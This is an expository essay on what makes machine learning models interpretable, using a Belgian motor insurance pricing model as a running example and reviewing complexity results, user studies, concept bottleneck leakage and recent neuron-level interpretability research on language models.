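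| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

One class of models is "more c-interpretable" than another for a given question if the question is in a strictly easier complexity class for the first than for the second. By this standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than neural networks for every question, and linear models are for every question except counting. Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are more interpretable overall, which fits researchers' lack of agreement about which is easier to understand.

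Most of these rankings assume only that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check have no fast method for solving them. Ranking decision diagrams above neural networks on minimum sufficient reasons requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ. Neither assumption had been proved or refuted as of early December 2026. Using further assumptions from a finer-grained theory of complexity, Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

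Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, apply the same approach to additive models without surfaces. When inputs are continuous, minimum sufficient reasons are fast to find if the curves are splines but hard to find if they come from neural networks. The difference disappears when each input has a short list of possible values, because a program can then replace every curve with a table. Many motor insurance inputs, such as age in whole years, are of this kind.

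Bassan and colleagues show that, even then, it is hard to determine whether an input ever affects a yes-or-no decision. It does so only if some combination of the other contributions brings the total close enough to the threshold, and there may be a huge number of combinations to try.

In a model with only curves, a program can find the lowest possible prediction by taking the lowest point of each curve. But when surfaces link the inputs, the value of one input that gives the lowest prediction can depend on the values of others. The five surfaces in the Belgian model happen to link their six inputs without forming a loop, so a program that tabulated them could still work through the inputs one at a time. This shortcut would not be available in a model with a surface for every pair of inputs.

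Computational complexity gives definite results about how hard a class of models is for a computer to analyze, not about whether a person can follow a particular model. A linear model with 100,000 inputs rates well by this measure, though nobody could read it. A neural network with ten yes-or-no inputs rates badly because its class does, although a laptop could try all 1,024 input combinations almost instantly. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their notion of interpretability largely agrees with what researchers already believed, not that it is the right one. The measure is most useful for predicting whether an insurer's software could answer customers' questions exactly and on time.

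### What the conditions assume about people

Being able to predict a model's outputs may not be the same as understanding the model, as with the broker who knows an insurer's prices only from experience. Barbiero and colleagues agree that this ability is "essential (but not enough)", and they rely on structural invariance for the rest.

It is not clear that structural invariance can do so. Barbiero and colleagues write their conditions in terms of the function that a model computes. An enormous network that had learned the lamp's rule would compute the same function as the short formula, so the researcher would have to call both interpretable or neither. Yet they also reject models that combine concepts through a deep network, on the grounds that such networks can represent almost any function. They do not say whether the condition applies to the function a network has learned or to every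 function it might have learned. A deep network that happened to learn a straight line would pass only under the first reading.

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, give an earlier definition that is stricter about a model's inner workings. They require each intermediate result in the model to match a step in a person's own reasoning, to within a tolerance δ, and measure the share of cases in which this happens. The broker's mental model would fail this test if it shared no steps with the insurer's. A good explanation might also fail, because people reach the same conclusion in different ways. In Pan and Zhang's example, one person recognizes a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, while another sees a vertical line and a plus sign.

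Structural invariance requires only that a matching function exist in the user's hypothesis space, so a user can meet this condition without knowing which function the model is. An actuary who understands linear functions can reason about any linear pricing formula, but cannot predict a premium without being told the coefficients. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user whose hypothesis space contains the model can predict its results. This follows only if the user has also been taught which function in that space the model is.

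The most serious difficulty is that every user-based definition takes the user's mental model as known. Barbiero and colleagues say that the properties of the hypothesis space "are assumed to be given". In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they argue that once the premises are fixed, checking a model against them requires mathematics or measurement, not a study of users. This is correct and an advantage, since two people can agree on whether a model is linear. But they can still disagree about whether actuaries think in linear terms, which the formulas cannot settle.

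Pan and Zhang doubt that anyone could write down a person's mental model in full. A person may have infinitely many ways of recognizing an object, may be unaware of some of them, and uses mechanisms that science barely understands. Instead, they train a network one layer at a time, show a user how each unit responds to a range of examples, and keep the units that the user says match a meaningful concept. The user's report replaces the unknown mental model, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction because people can wrongly believe that they understand a unit.

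## Experiments on whether people understand interpretable models

Experiments can test whether actuaries think in terms of curves, or whether anyone can follow 36 surfaces. Since 2018, several research groups have given people models that researchers usually call interpretable and measured what people could do with them. People often did worse than the models' reputation suggests.

### Testing with people and without them

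Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations of interpretability into three kinds, according to how closely they match real use:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** observes real users doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Researchers measure whether the model helps, for instance by letting the doctors catch more errors. An important comparison is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.
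- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. It costs less because the participants don't have to be specialists.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs, and measure that.

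Sparsity, additivity, monotonicity and smoothness are all proxies in this sense. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the last two as "interpretability axioms." The six insurance requirements therefore amount to a functionally grounded evaluation, and Laub and colleagues did not add a test with users.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies for interpretability most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Researchers often skip these experiments and argue from a model's form alone. For example, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) calls additive models interpretable because the whole model is easy to visualize. People may still misread a model when they can see all of it.

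### Following a calculation

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network. The models used two to five inputs with labels such as "a" and "b", so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject.

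Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one case. For the regression and the network, a worksheet listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks to fill in. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the model's new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no new blanks to fill in.

| Model | Predicted the output | Answered the what-if question | Did both |
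|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable if people beat chance on both tasks. The tree and the regression pass, but the network fails because its score of 54% could easily be luck. This standard is low. If everyone who did not know the answer guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of participants knew what the regression would predict. The equivalent figures are 54% for the tree and 20% for the network.

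Logistic regression is a generalized linear model, the type that actuaries have used for decades. These participants correctly predicted its output only slightly more often than the network's, a difference that could be due to chance. The worksheets may explain this, since they turned both tasks into a series of sums, which people can complete with little idea of how the result depends on the inputs. The regression had a clearer advantage on the what-if question, which had no worksheet.

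The study also tested a possible proxy for interpretability, the number of operations a model needs for one prediction. People took longer as this number rose, sometimes spending more than half an hour on a network, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. No tree or regression needed that many, so the failures could be due to the length of the calculation, the type of model, or both.

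### What makes rules hard to use

A count of operations treats every step as equally difficult. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether some kinds of complexity are worse than others. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, like those a computer might learn. The rules described which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, again so that nobody could use prior knowledge.

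The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They analyzed responses from 367 of the 900 and excluded the rest, mainly because many failed the practice questions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a suggested one, or judge whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

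People slowed down most when a rule set introduced new concepts, meaning terms defined for a combination of conditions and used in later rules. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, whereas each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination in full instead of naming it. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people may have to consult two lines instead of one when a concept is named.

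This is a problem for simple measures of sparsity, which count a familiar term and an unfamiliar one equally. An insurer could use fewer plots by combining several inputs into a new "driving environment score," but actuaries would then have to remember what the score means. The result may not apply to terms readers already know well. For example, an actuary probably reads "bonus-malus score" faster than a full description of a driver's past claims.

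None of these kinds of complexity significantly changed how often people were right, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who could not do the task. In their pilot studies, people who had to answer quickly made many more mistakes. A call-center employee with a customer waiting would probably make mistakes on complex rules that these participants only took longer to read.

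Accuracy did depend on the type of question and was lowest for what-if questions. These questions matter most for the insurance definition because it concerns cause and effect in the model. A researcher who tests only whether people can predict outputs may therefore overestimate how well a model meets that definition.

### Reading curves and surfaces

The two 2019 studies did not include additive models with interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a small online test of how well people read such models. Twenty-five participants, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals.

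Participants used two kinds of model. One showed a curve for the hour and heatmaps for its interactions with other inputs. The other replaced the heatmaps with separate curves for different conditions, such as a curve for the hour on working days and another for the hour on days off.

| Participants | Correct with separate curves | Correct with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 54% | 34% |
| The 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |

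Experience did not help people read the heatmaps, although experts in machine learning see such plots often. The study is weak evidence for the size of the gap, because it was small and its authors had designed the model that scored better. They also did not vary the order of the two models, so practice or fatigue could have affected the scores. Still, two-thirds of the answers based on heatmaps were wrong, even though many researchers consider these plots readable.

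*FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying interactions in black-box models, reports a similar difficulty. All the participants in its user study had a lot of experience in machine learning, and they found the display of interaction effects the hardest part.

In the Belgian insurance model, an actuary could replace the surface for fuel type and vehicle age and the main curve with one vehicle-age curve for each fuel, without changing the predictions. The surface for longitude and engine power would be harder to replace because both inputs vary continuously. The modeler would have to divide one of them into ranges, which could make the predictions less accurate. In the 2026 paper's tests on 24 datasets, models with surfaces predicted better on 11, models with separate curves predicted better on one, and there was no clear difference on the other 12.

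Separate curves are also harder to use when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the bicycle model, temperature affects rentals during the day but has little effect at night, so it has different curves for different hours. Changing the hour from evening to night can therefore also change the contribution of temperature. A dotted line on the plot for the hour marks such points, and someone who overlooks it will get the what-if answer wrong.

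### Using a model and correcting its mistakes

People can answer questions about a model correctly and still use it badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York City's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

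In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and the other half saw only the predictions. The researchers chose the apartments and adjusted the models so that both gave almost the same prices. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how they presented the model. The two-input formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

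This model is sparse, additive and smooth, and its predicted price rises with both inputs. It would easily meet the requirements on the insurance list if they were adapted for apartments.

People who saw this formula were the best at predicting the model's output. The test statistics imply that their average error was nearly 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups', which is a large effect. People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Showing the calculation helped people predict the output only when the calculation was short.

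Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to make better use of it. For ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate than the participants' own estimates, so following it closely would have made their estimates more accurate. But people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. All four groups did better than people with no model.

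The formula has a weakness that anyone can find by reading it. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. A careful person should see that the higher price is implausible and reduce it. But people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. The difference was about $37,000, according to the published statistics. This is small compared with a price of $1.5 million, but it is the opposite of the expected effect, since visible formulas are supposed to help people catch mistakes.

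The second experiment divided all prices by ten, to bring them closer to typical American prices, and the results showed the same pattern. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula disappeared. In the fourth, participants did not make their own estimates first, and the disadvantage returned, but it disappeared again when a message warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

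Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed what was odd about the apartment. The effect of the warning supports this explanation and suggests cheap remedies for an insurer, such as flagging unusual customers or asking staff for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

A readable formula can still help people find errors, as it did for the researchers who ran these experiments. They saw how much the formula added to the predicted price for each bathroom, worked out where this would make the prediction wrong, and built the test around it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants had a different task, which was to judge one apartment after another. An actuary who audits a pricing model before its release is more like the researchers, while an employee who approves individual quotes is more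 like the participants.

### Data scientists looking for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people whose job includes checking models in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for inspecting it. Six had an additive model with a plot for each input, and the other five had a black box and SHAP, a post-hoc tool that divides each prediction among the inputs.

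The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another participant, who had the additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

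On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

This result bears on Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that interpretability helps people find problems nobody has anticipated. The plot showed the fault clearly, but most people who looked at the plot either missed the fault or accepted it. The experiment had no group without a tool, so it doesn't measure how much the plots helped, but it shows that an insurer cannot assume its staff will question a strange bend in a curve just because they can see it.

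Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. People with the additive model read the plots more accurately than people with SHAP, were more confident in their understanding, and reported less mental effort. This supports the case for inherently interpretable models, but the two tools also drew different kinds of charts, and better charts might improve the results for SHAP.

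About half the people in the survey saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but they were no less likely to call it ready for use, and few voiced suspicion. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness.

Many participants also misunderstood what the plots measured. When asked what the score on a single input's plot represented, about 2% described it accurately and another 7.5% were partly accurate. Nearly half did not understand it at all, and participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. An actuary who made that mistake with the invented pricing example would read the +0.20 for age as a claim rate, not as a contribution on the log scale.

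People who read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the flawed model, as were people with more machine learning experience. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and it found only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that understanding the plots made people more cautious. But it suggests that teaching people to read a model might improve their decisions about it.

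### What "easily understood" could mean

The word "understood" in the insurance definition could refer to at least four abilities:

| Ability | Example in insurance |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Estimating a driver's premium before the computer calculates it |
| Answering what-if questions | Telling a customer how a claim would change the premium |
| Catching errors | Noticing that the age curve jumps for no good reason |
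| Making better decisions | Setting prices closer to what drivers actually cost |

A model that helps people with one of these may not help with the others. People could predict the short apartment formula's output much more easily, but their decisions were no closer to its good advice, and they were slightly worse at correcting its bad advice. An insurer that wants all four benefits would have to test for each.

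The insurance definition fits the second ability best. On this reading, people understand a pricing model if they can correctly say how its prediction changes with the inputs. This is a reasonable standard, and an insurer could test it in an afternoon. But people could meet it and still overlook faults in the model, so calling the model interpretable would not show that anyone had checked it successfully.

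The word "easily" also needs a standard. Doing better than chance isn't enough for an insurer whose staff explain premiums to customers, because someone who answers 64% of yes-or-no questions correctly would mislead more than a third of the customers who ask. It might be better to compare the model with the realistic alternative, such as a black box with good post-hoc plots. If actuaries answer the same questions equally well with both, the additive form has not made cause and effect any easier for them to understand.

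Such tests could also help an insurer choose among additive models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can look different when plotted, which raises the question of which one best serves a particular user. An insurer could use most of the insurance requirements to help produce several equally accurate models, then test its actuaries on them and keep the one they read most reliably.

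The experiments support sparsity most clearly, since using fewer inputs made it easier for people to predict a visible formula's output. The additive model's advantage over SHAP gives some support to additivity, at least for curves. None of the experiments compared a monotone curve with one that dips, or a smooth curve with a jagged one, so they don't show whether monotonicity and smoothness help people understand a model.

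Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2020. The 2026 bicycle test supports the finding that what-if questions are difficult, and extends it to additive models with surfaces. The test did not cover finding mistakes or making decisions, so it provides no evidence for or against the earlier results on those tasks.

### From online participants to actuaries

Almost all participants in the largest experiments came from websites that pay people for short tasks. They had a few minutes of instruction, little reason to care about the model, and often no chance to use what they knew. Slack et al. and Lage et al. deliberately removed all familiar subject matter. This made their comparisons fairer, but it also removed an actuary's main advantage, which is knowledge of the subject. Someone who has priced motor insurance for 20 years can compare a curve with what they know about drivers, and may have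 weeks to study it.

The order of difficulty is therefore more likely to carry over to actuaries than the scores are, and it would be wrong to conclude that actuaries would score 64% on a regression. If people find long formulas harder to predict than short ones because their attention and memory are limited, training may reduce the difference without removing it.

Experience was associated with more accurate reading in the survey of data scientists but not in the bicycle test with heatmaps. Both groups knew more about models than about the subject matter. The 11 data scientists rated their familiarity with the income data at only 2 out of 7. People who worked with such data every day might have questioned the jump at 38 sooner, but they might also have found it easier to invent a reason for it.

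Customers are more like the online participants, since most have no training in statistics and only a few minutes to spend on a premium. The results are therefore a better guide to whether customers could understand a pricing model than to whether actuaries could.

Only a test with members of a profession can show how well that profession reads a model. Hegselmann and colleagues published such a test in 2020, in which they evaluated additive models with interactions by testing them with doctors. For the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, researchers could give pricing actuaries the 12 Belgian plots, ask how particular drivers' predictions would change, and hide a few faults in the curves for them to find. A second group could do the same tasks with a black box and post-hoc plots. Comparing the groups would show whether the model's form helps the actuaries it is meant to benefit.

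## Whether a neural network can count as interpretable

Nobody has yet tested whether actuaries can use the plots of the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, but Laub and colleagues conclude that it is interpretable anyway. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is interpretable in a domain if it meets requirements chosen to make cause and effect within it transparent and easy for people to understand.
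2. Those requirements do not concern the role of every parameter.
3. Some models built from neural networks meet the requirements.
4. Therefore, some models built from neural networks are interpretable.

The conclusion follows from the definition and the claim that some networks satisfy it. The premise about parameters only rules out the objection that a network is uninterpretable just because its individual weights mean nothing.

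### A list and its purpose

Under the definition, the requirements are "chosen to make" a model easy to understand, but requirements chosen for that purpose can fail to achieve it. The definition is better read as also requiring that they succeed. Whether some networks satisfy it then depends on whether people understand them, and people's poor scores with heatmaps are a reason to doubt that a readable form is enough.

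An additive model made of neural networks can be as interpretable as one made of splines. Suppose an insurer's actuaries can easily read a spline model, and an engineer trains a subnetwork to reproduce each of its curves and surfaces so closely that nobody could tell the plots apart. The two models now give the same premiums, and the actuaries would use the same plots to answer any question about them. If the spline model is interpretable to these actuaries, so is the one made of neural networks. This argument doesn't depend on a list of requirements for interpretability. It shows only that the networks make the model no harder to understand, not that either model is easy to understand.

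Removing connections can make a neural network readable. The 281-parameter network mixes age and bonus-malus score in both of its hidden layers, which have 20 and 10 units. Suppose the engineer splits both layers in half, so that one half uses only age and the other only the score. This removes 20 connections from the first layer and 100 from the second. The remaining 161 parameters are still meaningless individually, but the prediction on the log scale is now a constant plus two curves, one for age and one for the score, which fit on one page. However, the network can no longer represent an interaction between age and score.

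One remaining difference is that a spline follows a known formula between its knots, whereas a subnetwork could behave unexpectedly between the points on a plot. Laub and colleagues recognize part of this difference when they write that a lattice is interpretable at the level of its parameters, while a subnetwork is interpretable through its plot. The difference doesn't matter for whole-number ages, because a table can cover them all. It can matter for location. Belgium is about 280 kilometers wide, so a heatmap with 100 columns samples the surface every 2.8 kilometers and could miss a narrow peak. An insurer that prices by postal code could avoid this problem by tabulating the surface at the coordinates of every code.

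### A monotone network that nobody can read

Deep networks with guaranteed monotonicity are a good test of whether requirements on outputs alone are enough to make a model interpretable, because engineers can build these networks without making anything inside them visible.

One method begins with an ordinary network g that combines all the inputs. The engineer limits its weights so that the output can never change by more than λ when the bonus-malus score, x₁, changes by one point. The final model adds a straight line to this network:

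f(x) = g(x) + λx₁

If the score rises by one point, g can fall by at most λ and the added term rises by exactly λ, so the total cannot fall, whatever the other inputs are. Another method restricts every weight on the paths from the score to the output to zero or positive values, and uses units whose output never falls as their input rises. When the score rises, each layer's outputs then rise or stay the same.

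A network of this kind can also be smooth and ignore irrelevant inputs, and an analyst can rank the remaining inputs by permutation importance. It would then meet every requirement on the insurance list that concerns outputs. But an actuary could say only that one more point would raise a driver's log prediction by between 0 and 2λ. The prediction might rise by 1% for one driver and 10% for another, depending on their other inputs, so a single curve could not describe the effect.

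Even if a network were monotonic in every input, someone would still have to run it to compare most pairs of drivers. If its prediction rises with each of nine inputs, monotonicity determines which of two drivers gets the higher prediction only when one of them is worse in all nine respects. If the inputs were independent and rarely tied, this would happen for 1 pair in 256.

So the insurance list depends on its requirements about form.

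### Contributions without reasons

An additive network with a dozen plots meets the requirements on form. It is less clear whether an extension that Laub and colleagues recommend, in which a subnetwork takes an image or text as its input, also meets them. They write that an insurer could then understand how the image or text contributes to the prediction, independently of the other inputs.

Suppose an insurer adds a photograph of each car to its model, and one driver's photograph contributes +0.30 on the log scale. Anyone can see from this that the photograph raised the predicted claim rate by 35%, but not why. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the insurer can't show how the contribution depends on them in a curve or table. The insurer couldn't tell the driver whether the cause was a dent, a racing stripe or the house in the background.

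Strictly, the extended model fails the insurance list, which requires an exact description of how each input relates to the output, because it gives only a single number for each photograph. The rest of the model also becomes harder to interpret. A photograph shows roughly how old a car is, so the image subnetwork could capture part of the effect that the vehicle-age curve used to describe. That curve would still be exact, but it would no longer include everything the model had learned about vehicle age.

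The insurer can restrict the photograph's contribution to between −0.10 and +0.10. The unexplained part can then lower a prediction by at most 10% or raise it by at most 11%, and the actuary can fully explain the rest. That may be enough for setting prices in bulk, but it would not satisfy a customer whose complaint was about the photograph.

A subnetwork for text raises the same difficulty, but one for a category with thousands of values, such as occupation, does not. Its contributions form a table with one number per occupation. The table is too long to read in full, but anyone can look up entries and compare them.

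Lipton argued that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The behavior of a neural network with two inputs fits on one heatmap, while the coefficients of a linear model with 5,000 inputs would fill about 100 pages at 50 to a page. An auditor who must vouch for the whole model would be better off with the network. For working out how a change in one input affects the prediction, the linear model is at least as easy to use, because the answer is that input's coefficient multiplied by the change. This advantage shrinks if the inputs are so closely related that changing one realistically means changing hundreds.

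### Concepts that carry hidden information

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to deal with photographs. A network first estimates a list of concepts that people labeled in the training pictures, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. For a car, the concepts might be "bumper damaged" and "headlight broken," and the outcome might be the cost of repair. The step from pixels to concepts remains opaque, but people can read the step from concepts to cost and can correct a concept the network got wrong.

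This works only if each concept value measures the concept it is labeled with. It may not, because the exact size of a value can also carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

In an invented case, a network has one concept, "bumper damaged," and gives the probability p that it applies. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and the final formula is

cost in euros = 75 + 375 × log-odds

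Replacing a bumper costs €900 on an ordinary car and €1,800 on a luxury one. Training rewards accurate costs, and the list of concepts has no place for the make of car, so the network learns to report these values:

| Car in the photograph | Probability of damage | Log-odds | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.45 | −0.20 | about €0 |
| Damaged, ordinary make | 0.90 | 2.20 | about €900 |
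| Damaged, luxury make | 0.99 | 4.60 | about €1,800 |

If a tester counts any probability above one half as "yes," the network gets the concept right every time. The formula is short and its cause and effect are exact, but a claims handler would misread it. The handler would take 0.99 to mean greater confidence about the damage, when the higher number indicates a luxury car. If the handler lowered it to 0.90 because the photograph was slightly blurred, the estimate would halve, although the repair would cost the same.

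Leakage undermines the claim that a readable formula is enough to make a model interpretable, since a formula is only as clear as the meaning of its variables. The inputs to the Belgian insurance model mostly avoid this problem. A driver's age, for example, comes from a record rather than from a network trained to predict claims.

One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the formula uses it. Both damaged cars then have the value 1, so the formula must give them the same cost. If the two makes are equally common, the best single estimate is €1,350, which is wrong by €450 every time. Some leakage is still possible after rounding. With many concepts, a network could encode the make in wrong values for an unrelated concept, but a tester could detect this by checking that concept's accuracy.

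The engineer can also train the final formula on people's labels instead of the network's values, so the formula never learns to use information hidden in those values. Its predictions are again less accurate when the labels leave out something relevant.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to remove the causes of leakage, which they attributed to incomplete lists of concepts and to networks that estimate each concept separately, ignoring how concepts occur together. Their model estimates the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones, and adds a side channel for information that the list leaves out. The concepts no longer have to carry that information, but people can't interpret the side channel. The isolated residual that Barbiero and colleagues tested on language models in 2026 follows the same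 idea and has the same drawback. In the car example, adding "luxury make" to the list is the best and simplest remedy, but it depends on someone noticing that the concept is missing.

A rough test for leakage is to compare the accuracy of two final formulas, one using the network's concept values and the other using people's correct labels. If the network's values predict the cost better than the correct labels do, they must contain information beyond the concepts.

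### Knowing the internal computation

The opposing view is that plotting cannot make a neural network interpretable, because understanding a model means knowing how it computes its answers. A strict version is Leblanc's condition that understanding a model includes knowing the role of each parameter.

Requiring people to know the role of each parameter excludes too much if taken literally. A spline surface also has dozens of coefficients, each of which scales one small bump, but actuaries look at the surface and seldom think about the bumps. If they understand the surface anyway, knowing each parameter's role isn't necessary, and if they don't, much of what the profession calls interpretable shouldn't be called that. The requirement also oddly implies that a neural additive model becomes interpretable when an analyst tabulates a curve and deletes the subnetwork, even though the predictions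 and the plot the actuary sees stay the same.

A better argument for the opposing view is that a person who knows only how a model behaved on tested cases cannot rule out surprises on others, and knowing the mechanism might help. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check every case. A curve for the Belgian bonus-malus level has 23 values, so an actuary can look at all of them and know the curve completely. A language model with a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens can receive about 10³³ different ten-token prompts. Nobody will ever test them all, so the internal computation may be the best available evidence about how the model behaves on the rest.

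This is much of the reason for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to how a programmer might turn compiled software back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain harmful behavior in language models and perhaps reveal some of it in advance.

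### New evidence about neurons

For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. If that is right, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers must first train a second model to separate the concepts.

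In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples, now blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design, made worse by weak tools for inspecting it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

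Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one idea and extended to others connected to it. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," in which those two letters never appear side by side.

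The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how weak a response has to be before an analyst ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against putting too much confidence in the number.

Two later works tested parts of the idea more exactly. In one, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then measured how useful the descriptions were. A second model, given a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong responses with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Because these tests measure prediction, they are stronger evidence than an analyst's feeling that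 a description fits. The researchers also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it does the same job in both cases by promoting the word "John".

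*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure does not directly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, since a person can know what most of a machine's parts are and still know very little about how it works.

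### From neurons to a prediction

Someone who uses neurons to explain how an input affects a prediction has to follow the effect through all of them. In the 281-parameter network, a change in age can reach the output along 200 paths, because it passes through one of 20 units and then one of 10. Which paths are active, and how strongly, also depends on the bonus-malus score. If every unit had a perfect label, such as "young driver with a poor record," an actuary would know what the network detects but would still have to add up 200 effects to find out how the prediction changes when this driver turns 30. In the version with separate halves, age has 50 paths, all of which depend on age alone, so a single curve can replace them.

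A person cannot do the addition for a large language model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs on a single token. A set of neurons was enough if switching off all the others raised the model's average error by no more than 2.9%, a rule taken from the work by Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

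At ten seconds per neuron, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read the 286,000 clear labels that explain one token. Many of these neurons may contribute very little, so an analyst with a narrow question can often ignore most of them. Even so, Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post about an earlier method, put the human effort at a few hours for prompts of tens of words. Individual facts are also readable in the network but spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though these mostly represent related concepts.

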